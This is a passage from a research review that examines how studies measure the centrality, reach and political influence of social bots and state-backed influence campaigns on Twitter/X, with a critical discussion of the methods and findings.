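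An average PageRank has some global meaning. The bots' scores add up to the share of time that PageRank's random reader spends at bots, and their average is that total divided by the number of bots. In the Catalan core, bots were 15% of the accounts, and the average scores of bots and humans imply that the reader would spend about 9% of the time at bots. The average is a good measure of how much centrality the group holds for its size, though it doesn't describe a typical bot well.

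The ratio between two averages also depends on the damping factor, and it shrinks if the random reader jumps more often. A ratio of 1.8 in one network therefore can't be compared directly with a ratio of 1.3 from another study that used different settings.

### Medians, top ranks and matched accounts

The main alternatives to an average answer different questions. In the example with 100 humans and 100 bots, they give these results:

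| Method | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Humans lead by 1.8 to 1 | How much centrality does each group hold for its size? |
| Median | Equal | How central is the account in the middle of each group? |
| Random pairs | The human wins 50.5% of the time, with ties split equally | Does a human usually rank above a bot? |
| Top of the ranking | A human is first and everyone else ties | Who holds the most prominent places? |
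| Matching | Equal, if the popular human has no comparable bot | Do bots and similar humans differ? |

Means and medians can give opposite results in real data too. In the discussion of the 2016 presidential debate, the average bot had ten times as many followers as the average human, but the median bot had fewer than the median human. In retweet networks, medians can also hide differences between the groups, because both medians are zero if more than half of the accounts in each group receive no retweets. It would then be more informative to compare the percentage of bots and humans with at least one retweeter, and the number of retweets received by the top tenth of each group.

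Counting bots in the top ranks avoids this problem, but it ignores how far apart the accounts are. The gap between first and second place may be thousands of retweets, while the accounts in 50th and 51st place may be almost equal. The choice of 50 or 100 places is also arbitrary, so Schuchard and Crooks were sensible to use four cut-offs. However, their lists cover at most the top 0.03% of a network of 3.4 million accounts, so they don't show how central ordinary bots are.

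*The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* examines the hubs, the most retweeted 1% of accounts, in two opposing communities during Iran's 2021 presidential election. Their average complete automation probability was 0.81 in one community and 0.78 in the other. In the first community, no hub scored below 0.3, the researchers' cutoff for genuine users. The researchers concluded that the hubs were more likely bots.

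This result is striking evidence that bots can be central, but it needs two further comparisons. If less popular accounts had similar scores, the hubs' scores would only reflect a high level of apparent automation throughout the discussion. If many of the hubs belonged to newspapers or campaign offices, separating those accounts from the rest, as González-Bailón and De Domenico did, could change the conclusion.

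Matching deals with a different problem, the large differences in audience and activity between bots and humans. For each bot, a researcher looks for a human with a similar number of followers who posted and retweeted about as often, then compares how many retweets the two received. The regressions in the 2021 study also account for these differences, but matching needs fewer assumptions about the mathematical relationship between followers, activity and retweets received.

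Matching bots with similar human accounts can also leave out the accounts that matter most. There may be no bot comparable to a party leader with three million followers, and few people retweet as much as the busiest bots. In the 2016 US primaries, the average bot posted about 40 times as often as the average human, so a researcher would have had to look for matches among a small minority of very active people.

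Comparing bots with humans who have the same number of followers may remove part of the difference under study. If people ignore bots because their posts are dull, bots will attract fewer followers as well as fewer retweets, and the matched comparison will leave out some of their disadvantage. Matching suits testing whether automation affects an account's retweets once it has an audience, but not measuring how much attention bots receive overall.

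Matching bots with humans is also difficult when the detector uses the same information as the matching. Ferrara's ten features included the number of followers, friends and tweets, and how many users had added the account to a list. If a researcher matches a bot and a human on most of these numbers, the remaining reasons for their different labels may be trivial, such as a default profile or a location setting. Labels based only on the timing of posts would avoid this.

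### What the blue badge means now

The 2021 comparison relied on Twitter having checked who was behind a verified account. That changed after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Twitter had introduced the badge to verify the identity of prominent users such as celebrities and journalists, but the company then gave it to everyone who paid for a subscription, according to Scottish Legal News' *X fined €120 million for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) point out in *Renting credibility*, a commentary for the European consumer organisation BEUC, that X changed the badge's meaning but kept its appearance.

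The badge was one reason the European Commission fined X in December 2025. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission considered the badge's use for certified accounts misleading. In a statement quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations*, the Commission objected that "anyone can pay" for verified status without X meaningfully checking who runs the account.

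X proposed changes to the badge in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By July it was describing accounts with a blue badge as "premium" instead of "verified", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new label is more accurate, but researchers still cannot get the information they used to get from the badge.

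Applying the 2021 definitions to X today would put any bot with a paid badge in the media group. If 45 typical bots in the 1,000-account example bought badges, the average for badge holders would fall from 80 retweets to about 10, although the five original media accounts would be as popular as before. A newspaper account that behaves like a bot and has no paid badge would count as an unverified bot, which could make bots look more central.

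Samyn and Rossetti also want X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with the badge. If paying makes an account's posts more visible, an operator can pay to make a bot more central. Badge holders might then receive more retweets because they pay, regardless of who they are, and comparing them with other accounts would partly measure the effect of the subscription.

An older classifier that learned to treat the badge as a sign of a human could label a paying bot as human. The change also affects methods for finding political communities. Bruno and colleagues linked pairs of verified accounts when a significant number of the same unverified users had retweeted both, and grouped the linked accounts into communities. They labeled each community based on its verified members, and extended the labels to unverified users according to whom they retweeted. On X, this procedure would build its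 communities around paying subscribers.

Researchers could instead compile their own list of news outlets, politicians and journalists from sources outside X, such as parliamentary records and web audience data. González-Bailón and De Domenico already did this by hand for news outlets. A new list would differ from the set of accounts Twitter used to verify, so a different result on X could come from the new list as well as from a change in bots' behaviour. Researchers would also need data, and the European Commission has given X until January 2027 to carry out its plan for free access.

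Reanalysing old collections avoids most of these difficulties, provided the researchers saved each account's profile at the time. An account's current badge on X does not show whether Twitter had verified the account during the 2017 referendum.

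## How far the messages of bots travel

An account can be central in a network and still write posts that nobody repeats. To find out how far bots' messages travel, researchers need to measure separately how much bots post, how much of it other accounts pass on, and how many people see it. A bot's single post might reach a million people because one celebrity repeated it, so counts of posts and retweets don't show how many people saw them. If the bot labels are right, public data show directly how much bots post and fairly well how much of it is passed on, but they contain very little about the size of the audience.

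### How much bots post

For *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump*, Rossetti and Zaman (2023) collected 67.7 million tweets by 3.6 million accounts between 12 December 2019 and 24 March 2020. They labelled 24,150 accounts, or 0.7%, as bots. These accounts wrote 31% of the tweets, averaging about 870 each, compared with 13 for human accounts.

The detector accounts for part of this contrast. It uses only the retweet network to find accounts that retweet excessively, on the assumption that bots mostly retweet humans and humans seldom retweet bots. Accounts chosen for heavy retweeting will naturally produce a lot of tweets. Rossetti and Zaman also ran the detector on each day's retweets and kept every account flagged on at least one day, so a person who retweeted frantically on a single day of the trial could have been counted as a bot for the whole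 period. The researchers acknowledge this and define a bot as an account that retweets at an unusually high rate.

Much of what these bots posted came from other people. Of the 14,005 bots that supported Trump, 8,265 retweeted the same post, in which he complained about a senator who had voted against him. Of the 10,145 bots on the other side, 4,983 retweeted one post by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. Trump received 765,512 retweets from pro-Trump bots, more than twice as many as any other account. These retweets raised the counts under his posts, but they don't show that bots led anyone else to share them. The study can't be used to measure how often people retweeted the bots themselves, because its bot-detection method is based on the assumption that they rarely did.

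In Brazil, bots also wrote little of their own. *Echoes of Automation* covers more than 315 million tweets from August 2018 to June 2022 and identifies bots by applying three thresholds to BotometerLite scores. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, original tweets made up only 5–10% of what bots posted. At 0.9, replies rose from about 25% to nearly 80% of bot posts after the presidential election of October 2018, while they stayed between 20% and 40% of human posts.

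The share of replies could have jumped without the bots replying more, because it also rises when they make fewer posts of other kinds. Before the election, a group of bots might have made 25 replies and 75 other posts a day. If it then stopped most of its campaign retweeting and made 25 replies and 6 other posts a day, replies would rise from 25% to 81% of its posts. Daily totals would show whether the bots replied more or only made fewer other posts. Either way, a retweet network would leave out most of what these high-scoring accounts did after the election.

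### Early support for dubious articles

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that people pass on what bots post. The study tracked 120 websites that fact-checkers and news organisations had identified as regular publishers of misinformation. The sites published 389,569 articles from mid-May 2016 to the end of March 2017, and the researchers collected all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to these articles. For comparison, they collected 1.1 million tweets linking to 15,053 articles from seven fact-checking organisations. The paper shares some data with *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*, which Shao also led.

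In a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one of the dubious articles, Botometer labelled 6% as bots at a threshold of 0.5, and these bots had posted 31% of the tweets. The paper plots the scores of 915 such accounts. If the 31% comes from this sample, it is based on about 55 bots, and a few extremely active ones could have changed it a great deal. In a second sample, made up of the 961 most active sharers, 33% were bots, which supports the general pattern that bots post more than their share.

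Shao and colleagues found that humans did most of the retweeting, and that they retweeted articles posted by likely bots almost as much as articles posted by other humans. An article with twice as much bot activity as another also tended to have more than twice as much human activity. The researchers took this to mean that bots amplified the articles' reach among people.

Two other results count somewhat against the alternative explanation that appealing articles attract people and bots alike. First, the researchers did not find the same amplification for fact-checking articles, although some of those were popular too. Second, they took 60,000 accounts that had helped spread the 1,000 most viral dubious articles and examined the first hour after each article appeared on Twitter. Likely bots were more common in the first few seconds than later, so they can't simply have been reacting to existing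 human interest.

The researchers present the idea that early bots help an article go viral as a conjecture. Their timing analysis covers only articles that did go viral. If bots were equally common in the first seconds after the many unnoticed articles were shared, early support would make little difference. Some of the earliest accounts may also have been automated feeds that post every article from a site as it appears, in which case their speed would be weak evidence of a strategy.

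Bots also tried to get popular people to spread the articles. In tweets that linked to a viral article, the accounts with the highest bot scores tended to mention or reply to people with more followers than other accounts did. One account mentioned Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal voting. These mentions and replies don't show how many of the people addressed reshared the link.

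### True and false news without the bots

*The spread of true and false news online*, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, also from 2018, seems to give bots a much smaller role. The researchers compared the Twitter cascades of true and false stories, as judged by fact-checkers. False stories spread farther and faster, especially political ones. The largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. These figures count only the people who helped spread a story, so probably many more saw it.

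To test whether bots explained the difference, the researchers ran a bot detector on the accounts and, according to Digital Trends, removed every account that was more than 50% likely to be a bot. Vosoughi told MIT News that the differences between true and false news "stood". Bots had sped up the spread of both kinds at about the same rate, so the researchers concluded that false news spread farther because people were more likely to pass it on. Roy told Mother Jones he was surprised that bots "didn't play a starring role" (*Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth*, 2018). In the same article, Filippo Menczer, who worked on the study of low-credibility articles, warned against underestimating bots.

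The two findings are compatible because bots can add many retweets to false stories without being the reason false stories spread further than true ones. Suppose a typical false story gets 1,000 retweets and a typical true one gets 100, and bots are responsible for 30% of each. Without bots, the stories would get 700 and 70, so the false story would still get ten times as many retweets as the true one.

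Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that bots helped true and false stories equally, whereas Shao and colleagues found that bots amplified dubious articles but not those in their comparison group. However, that comparison group consisted of articles by fact-checkers, which often correct false claims, and bots might well spread ordinary true news but ignore corrections. The samples of false or dubious stories also differ. Shao and colleagues included everything that the 120 sites published, while Vosoughi, Roy and Aral included only stories that a fact-checker chose to examine. I expect most false stories to be too obscure for fact-checkers to examine.

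Neither study shows how many people would have retweeted the false stories if no bot had shared them. Removing bots from the data excludes the bots' own activity, but the data may still include retweets by people who saw a story because of a bot.

### Estimating a cascade without its bots

To make a counterfactual estimate of bots' effect on a retweet cascade, a researcher removes a set of bot accounts and estimates how much smaller the cascade would have been. The difficult part is deciding which human retweets would also have disappeared.

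Suppose a post gets 100 retweets, of which 10 came from bots and another 25 from people who received it through those bots, directly or further along the chain. Of those 25 people, 15 also followed someone else who had shared the post. Three estimates are possible:

| Assumption | Retweets lost |
|---|---|
| Only the bots' own retweets disappear | 10 |
| People with another source would have retweeted anyway | 20 |
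| Everyone who received the post through a bot is lost | 35 |

All three measures use the same cascade, and the highest result is more than three times the lowest. The first is easy to calculate but leaves out any effect on people. The other two require an estimate of how the post passed from account to account, like the one Rizoiu and colleagues made for the 2016 debate.

Shao and colleagues used a simpler version of the method on the 227,363-account network that also appears in *Anatomy of an online misinformation network*. They disconnected accounts one by one and recorded how many retweets and different articles were left. They repeated this in different orders, starting with the accounts that had the highest bot scores, the most retweeted accounts or the most active ones.

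Disconnecting the most retweeted accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, disrupted the network most. Disconnecting accounts in order of bot score was the second most effective way to reduce the number of different articles, and it also worked well for reducing retweets once about 10% of accounts had been disconnected. The researchers concluded that removing the small percentage of accounts most likely to be bots could almost eliminate links to this material.

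The test does not support such a strong conclusion. Bots were 6% of accounts in the random sample. If they were equally rare in this network, removing the 10% of accounts with the highest bot scores would also remove thousands of accounts labelled human. The test also assumes that nobody else would have posted the same links, which is doubtful for articles on popular websites. But it underestimates the role of bots that passed on other people's posts, because a retweet network does not attribute later retweets to them. The removal test on Spain's 2019 election has the same weakness.

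A platform could measure the bots' contribution more accurately, because it knows which posts appeared on each user's screen and could hide suspected bots' posts from a random group of users. But some of the hidden posts would still reach that group through people outside it, so the experiment would understate the bots' contribution.

### Coordinated accounts and their best possible positions

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, September 2026) takes a related approach but doesn't remove any accounts. It keeps each cascade as it was and compares how well coordinated accounts did with how well they could have done in the best possible positions. Some coordinated accounts may be bots, but others may be activists or paid staff, so the results apply to bots only indirectly.

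The first part of the study by Di Marco and colleagues uses 11.3 million tweets from the month before the British election of December 2019. Earlier researchers had identified coordinated accounts by how similar their retweets were. They had also reconstructed the retweet cascades from lists of who followed whom, assuming that people had retweeted a post from the most recent retweeter they followed. From 49,331 cascades, Di Marco and colleagues analysed the 4,116 that had at least 15 accounts, at least one of them coordinated, and no connected part with more than 4,000 accounts.

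Their measure of influence is the number of uncoordinated accounts that received a post directly from a coordinated one and retweeted it. An algorithm then finds the highest influence that the same number of coordinated accounts could have had anywhere in the cascade:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{observed influence}}{\text{highest possible influence}}$$

For example, six people retweet an author's post directly, and two more retweet it after seeing it from Rosa, one of the six. If the cascade has one coordinated account, its best position is the author's, with an influence of 6. If Rosa is the coordinated account, the observed influence is 2 and ρ is 0.33. A removal test would instead measure how many of the eight retweets the post would lose without Rosa, which is between one and three, depending on whether the two people who saw it from her would have found it elsewhere.

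In small British cascades with few coordinated accounts, those accounts sometimes achieved a large share of the influence available to them (ρ). In larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, the share was often only about 10%, which Di Marco and colleagues consider inefficient.

An influence of 10% of the maximum is low, but the maximum is a demanding standard. In most large cascades, the account that posted the original tweet must have the most influential position, and the collection included tweets by party leaders, whose place no group of supporters could take. For a small group, 10% could still be a lot. If 20 coordinated accounts in a cascade of 1,000 prompted 90 direct retweets, they would be responsible for 9% of the cascade with 2% of its accounts.

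The second part looks at state-backed campaigns whose accounts the platform had identified and removed. The data also include ordinary accounts that used the same hashtags at the same time. For each campaign, the researchers built a network in which edges run from an author to the accounts that reposted them. They then simulated spread with the independent cascade model:

1. All the campaign's accounts start out active, meaning that they have shared a message.
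2. Each newly active account gets one chance to activate each account that has reposted it before, with a probability of 0.3.
3. The process continues until a round activates nobody new, and the program counts the active accounts.

The researchers ran this simulation 20 times for each network. They compared the results with runs that started from an equal number of random accounts, and with runs that started from the accounts in the densest cores. In the 16 networks with at least 500 accounts, the random accounts usually did worst. The campaign accounts often came close to the core accounts, and they did better than the core accounts in most of the Iranian campaigns and in those from Ecuador and Cuba. Accounts in campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse than the core accounts.

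Other activation probabilities gave consistent results. The researchers also calculated ρ for cascades extracted from these networks, and most of the values were high. The contrast with Britain therefore seems to come more from the campaigns or the labels than from the choice of method. The researchers suggest that the British groups may have been ineffective, or that the detection procedure may have picked the wrong accounts.

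These simulations are good evidence that some campaigns had built positions from which messages could spread, but they probably overstate the reach of the campaigns as a whole. Before running them, the researchers kept only statistically significant connections and the largest connected part of each network. This would have removed any campaign account that nobody reposted and that had no strong ties of its own, leaving the more successful ones. The core accounts are also a fairly low standard for comparison, since some may be in the core only because they repost others, and an account that nobody reposts can't activate anyone in the simulation.

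### What retweets miss

All these methods count people who passed a message on. Most people who see a post do nothing visible, so a post with no retweets may still have had readers. Twitter did not show the public how often a post had appeared on users' screens until December 2022, after almost all the network data had been collected. These view counts can include the same person more than once and don't show whether anyone read the post.

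For earlier data, researchers can use follower lists to estimate a bot's potential audience. Rossetti and Zaman collected data on who followed whom among the accounts discussing the impeachment. More than 87% of each bot group's followers were on the same political side as the bots, and fewer than 6% of people who followed a bot followed bots on both sides. Among supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, bots that followed one another formed the centre of the network, and the human supporters around them were connected to the bots but not to each other. These bots could therefore reach an audience directly, but most of that audience already agreed with them. Using a model of opinion change, Rossetti and Zaman accordingly estimated that QAnon bots had less impact per account than other bots.

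A bot's follower list can overstate or understate its reach, because Twitter's main feed ranked posts by how likely each user was to respond and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. A bot with 10,000 followers might therefore appear in few of their feeds. But if the ranking took likes and retweets into account, a thousand bots could push a politician's post to people who followed neither the bots nor the politician. If those people retweeted the post, the network would show edges to the politician but no sign that the bots had helped.

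Trending lists can also give bots a reach that their position in the retweet network doesn't show. These lists show users terms that many accounts have suddenly begun to post. Bots that all use one hashtag within a few minutes may get it onto the list, where people who follow none of them will see it. The bots could do this with original posts that nobody retweets, and they would then have no incoming edges in the retweet network or be missing from it.

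Shao and colleagues explain that a retweet goes to all of the retweeter's followers, but a reply appears only to the person it answers and to users who follow both accounts. Replies are therefore a poor way for a bot to reach its own followers. But anyone who opens the original post can read the replies below it, and a president's post may have a very large audience. The Brazilian bots that mainly replied may have been seen far more, or far less, than one would estimate from their retweets.

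Bots can also reduce how many people see someone else's message, even if nobody retweets the bots. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes how spambots did this on X in 2023. The company had begun to place replies from paying accounts above others, and spambots used this to fill the space under popular Chinese-language posts with sexual advertisements, displacing genuine replies. Three prominent political bloggers said the spam had made users less willing to join discussions.

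### X's takedowns before the 2026 midterms

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. About 200 of them posted about artificial intelligence and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate", according to the statement quoted in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The posts claimed that AI data centres were straining the electricity grid and raising prices, and some included cartoons of operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not disclose what the other accounts had posted, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026).

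The figure of 200,000 describes the size of the operation, but not how much the accounts posted or how many people they reached. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, tried to find out. Linvill took an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, from screenshots that X had published and searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had apparently suspended each account after two or three posts. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

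The 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200, so they don't show that most of the bots had no engagement, as news reports claimed. The search would have missed accounts that never used the hashtag, and posts without likes, replies or retweets may still have been viewed. Still, an account that posts two or three times before its suspension has little chance to find an audience, so Linvill is probably right about the accounts he found. X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September and must have brought the campaign far more attention than the bots did.

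OpenAI had already exposed what may be the same campaign. Its report *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons about electricity prices. Likely fake accounts then posted these on X with #capacityauction and other hashtags. At least two of the images that X showed in August had appeared in OpenAI's June report. OpenAI said the campaign gained little traction. Its investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

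In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had removed before that year's midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) recalls the results of the analysis, in which DiResta's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory took part. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes, but the most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements. Average engagement would hide both facts, and a researcher who had only the number of tweets would greatly overestimate the networks' reach.

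X announced another takedown on 14 October 2026, less than three weeks before the midterms. It had suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026). X said the networks had used fake accounts to post and amplify content about candidates "across the political spectrum", but it did not break the total down by country.

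On 30 October the research firm Graphika reported that a long-running Chinese campaign known as Spamouflage was posing as American voters on X, and that one account seemed to have replaced another that had been removed. Graphika also found an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun to post pro-China material and divisive content about the United States (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). Graphika couldn't determine whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it. Its followers had presumably followed it for posts about culture, so the follower count doesn't reliably show how many American voters saw the political posts.

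Linvill saw "no chance" of Spamouflage swaying any real political conversation, because its accounts are so bad at imitating Americans. He thought the network had been more effective at suppressing information, since its accounts often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

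## Whether a central position shows influence on people

A high rank in a retweet network shows, at best, that people passed an account's posts on, but some researchers have drawn much larger conclusions. Stella and colleagues wrote in their paper on Catalonia that such manipulation can affect "millions of people's voting behavior". In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) quote this and similar claims, and object that such conclusions rest mainly on what the posts contained and how often users engaged with them.

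To get from a central position to influence, three things have to be true:

1. People retweet the account, so others see its posts.
2. Those who see the posts include people whose opinions or behaviour could change.
3. The posts change them.

A bot's central position in a network is not enough to show that it influenced people. A bot can become central by retweeting other accounts, even if nobody sees its posts. Retweets by people show that somebody saw the bot's posts, but the network contains no data on whether those readers could change their minds or did so.

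### Followers, retweets and mentions

"Influence" on Twitter can mean several things, even without any data on opinions. In *Measuring User Influence in Twitter*, Cha, Haddadi and colleagues (2010) ranked users separately by followers, retweets received and mentions. With Twitter's permission, they collected nearly complete data in 2009, including 1.76 billion tweets. They compared the rankings of the 6.2 million users who had posted at least ten tweets, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

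| Rankings compared | All users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Cha and colleagues consider the figures for all users misleading, because many accounts tie at the bottom with few followers and no retweets or mentions. Among popular accounts, the number of followers did not predict the number of retweets well. Selecting users by follower count weakens any correlation with followers, because the selected users differ less, but the results were similar when the researchers selected users by retweets or mentions. Only Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy were in the top 20 for followers, retweets and mentions.

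The researchers also tried ranking users by how much they tweeted and by how many accounts they followed. They dropped both measures because robots topped the first ranking and spammers topped the second. Out-degree in a retweet network has a similar weakness.

Retweets are a closer measure of influence than follower counts, because someone has to act to retweet a post. But even the estimate that bots were 2.5 times as influential as humans in the 2016 debate does not measure anyone's opinion of the candidates.

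### Bots that researchers ran themselves

Researchers who run a bot know that it is one, and can watch how people respond to it. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) did this by accident at first, as they describe in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*. They had written a program to collect data from aNobii, a social network for book lovers. Using an account called lajello with an empty profile, the program visited every profile it could reach about twice a month. In July 2010 aNobii began to let users see who had visited their pages, and people started writing to lajello.

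By the end, 1,263 people had left the bot 2,435 public messages, although it had written nothing itself. Only one user, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people. The bot scored between the 96th and 99th percentiles on PageRank and HITS in both the contact and message networks.

In November 2011 the researchers used lajello to send about 3,000 messages to Italian users, each suggesting a particular person to add as a contact. Over the next 36 hours, 361 users added at least one contact, and 52% of them (about 190 people) added the person lajello had suggested. Users therefore followed roughly 6% of the suggestions. aNobii's administrators then suspended the account and deleted the messages, so the final figure might otherwise have been somewhat higher.

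The bot caused at least some of these new contacts. About 1,200 of its suggestions named a person chosen at random, and around 20 of those led to a new contact, which is very unlikely to happen by chance on a site with 180,000 users. So a bot can cause people to act. It is much less clear whether lajello's popularity helped. Its suggestions worked better on people who had already written to it, but those people may simply have been more sociable. To test the effect of a central position, the researchers would have needed to compare lajello with an unknown bot sending the same messages.

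Murthy, Powell and colleagues (2016), in *Bots and Political Influence*, tried something similar in a real political discussion, without success. Before the British general election of May 2015, they asked 12 volunteers to open new Twitter accounts and tweet about three political broadcasts. They used commercial software to attach bots to half of the accounts. Every five minutes, the bots tried to follow as many as 100 accounts that had used the broadcast's hashtag, and retweeted posts that contained it.

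The paper gives results for nine accounts, none of which received any retweets or mentions in conversations of 63,000 to 99,000 tweets. The five accounts that followed others, presumably the ones with bots, had about five followers on average, and the other four had one.

Since neither group gained influence, the experiment can't show whether a bot adds to the influence of an account that already has some. It does suggest that a few evenings of automated activity are not enough to get an unknown account noticed. Murthy and colleagues attribute this to a lack of followers, money and expertise. They add that operators who hijack established accounts may do far better, and that "the most effective bots may be the ones we cannot study".

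### Thirty-nine bots and eight hashtags

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, had more success because they built an audience first. Students at the Technical University of Denmark created 39 bots that posed as people in the San Francisco area. The bots followed accounts that were likely to follow back and unfollowed those that didn't. Whenever someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. The bots had around 25,000 followers when the experiment began in November 2014.

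The bots then introduced eight new hashtags, such as #getyourflushot and #turkeyface, and the researchers recorded which followers retweeted the posts. They wanted to know whether repetition or variety of sources mattered more. Under simple contagion, every post has the same separate chance of success:

$$P(\text{retweet}) = 1-(1-\rho q)^N$$

Here *N* is the number of posts that bots put in a person's feed, *q* is the chance that the person sees a given post, and *ρ* is the chance that the person retweets a post they have seen. Under complex contagion, the chance depends instead on how many different accounts the person saw using the hashtag, and it rises steeply around some threshold. One post from each of five bots is therefore more effective than five posts from one bot under complex contagion, whereas the two are equally effective under simple contagion.

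The researchers couldn't observe *q*, so they tried a range of values. Complex contagion fitted the data better at all of them.

The hashtags were new to Twitter, so the bots clearly started their spread. The finding about several sources is less certain, because nobody assigned people at random to follow one bot or five. Someone who has followed back five strangers may also be quicker to retweet a stranger. If the finding is right, five obscure bots with the same followers could have more influence than one well-placed bot, and a centrality ranking of individual accounts would not show this.

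This evidence concerns only retweeting. Mønsted and colleagues did not check whether anyone got a flu shot, and none of their hashtags supported a party or candidate. Bail and colleagues consider it highly unethical for researchers to run a political equivalent by sending troll-style messages to the public. For political opinions, the best evidence comes from people who encountered such accounts outside an experiment.

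### Americans who encountered Russian trolls

The most detailed studies of opinion concern the Internet Research Agency, whose accounts were run largely by people, so the results apply to bots only by analogy. Bots can post more than paid trolls, but most bots of that period were probably worse at arguing.

Bail and colleagues used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter identified 4,256 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, so the researchers could find respondents who first interacted with one between the surveys, for example by liking its tweet or following someone who mentioned it. They compared 44 such people with 1,106 who had had no contact and found no significant change in any of six outcomes. Four outcomes were survey measures of political views and of feelings about the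 other party, and two were based on the political accounts that respondents followed.

This is a weak test because one group had only 44 people. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. A second analysis covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people with contact, which roughly halves the margin. It also found no effect, but it measured only where people placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative.

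Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 election. They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April and October and asked them after the election how they had voted. They also collected all 1.2 billion posts made during those eight months by the accounts these users followed. The data show which posts could have appeared in each user's feed, but not which ones the user read.

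Most of the Russian posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and exposure was very uneven. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the exposures, so a few prominent accounts were responsible for most of the reach. But 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the election campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

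The argument that central accounts influence people looks weakest here, because the people most exposed to posts that favoured Trump already supported him. A year later, Bail and colleagues similarly found that contact with trolls was most common among people who were very interested in politics and followed mainly their own side.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. They estimated the change in Trump's vote among respondents at −0.18 percentage points (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78). The upper end is just above the 0.77 points by which he won Wisconsin. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points in the whole electorate if other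 voters were unaffected.

Neither team could assign exposure at random, so neither can rule out that something else affected the exposed people's views. Comparing each person's earlier and later answers removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as party loyalty. Influences that changed between those answers could hide a real effect only if they pushed the exposed people in the opposite direction at the same time, which is possible but not very likely among committed partisans in the middle of a campaign.

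*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that did find that people tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after the agency's automated accounts had contacted them. These findings are correlational, according to the working paper. The agency chose whom to contact, and it may have picked people who were becoming more active anyway.

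### Ties between activists

Bots might also harm a movement without persuading anyone. For *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) collected 2.5 million tweets about Black Lives Matter from 7 and 8 June 2020, two weeks after the death of George Floyd. They kept the 92,078 accounts in the 2-core of the retweet network and labelled 55% of them as bots. They then mapped retweets among the same accounts on 1 and 2 September.

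For 3,291 people, the researchers calculated a clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a person's human contacts that are connected to each other. Someone with four contacts has six pairs, so three connected pairs give a coefficient of 0.5. The more links a person's contacts had to bots in June, the more the coefficient tended to fall by September. Close-knit groups of accounts showed the same pattern, and the declines were concentrated among supporters of the movement.

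The result for individuals is fairly fragile. After a correction for overlap between people's networks, the overall coefficient is −0.040 with a standard error of 0.019, which is only just significant. When supporters are analysed separately from everyone else, the coefficients imply that clustering rose with bot exposure among non-supporters of the movement. Li and colleagues put more emphasis on the group results, which did not need this correction.

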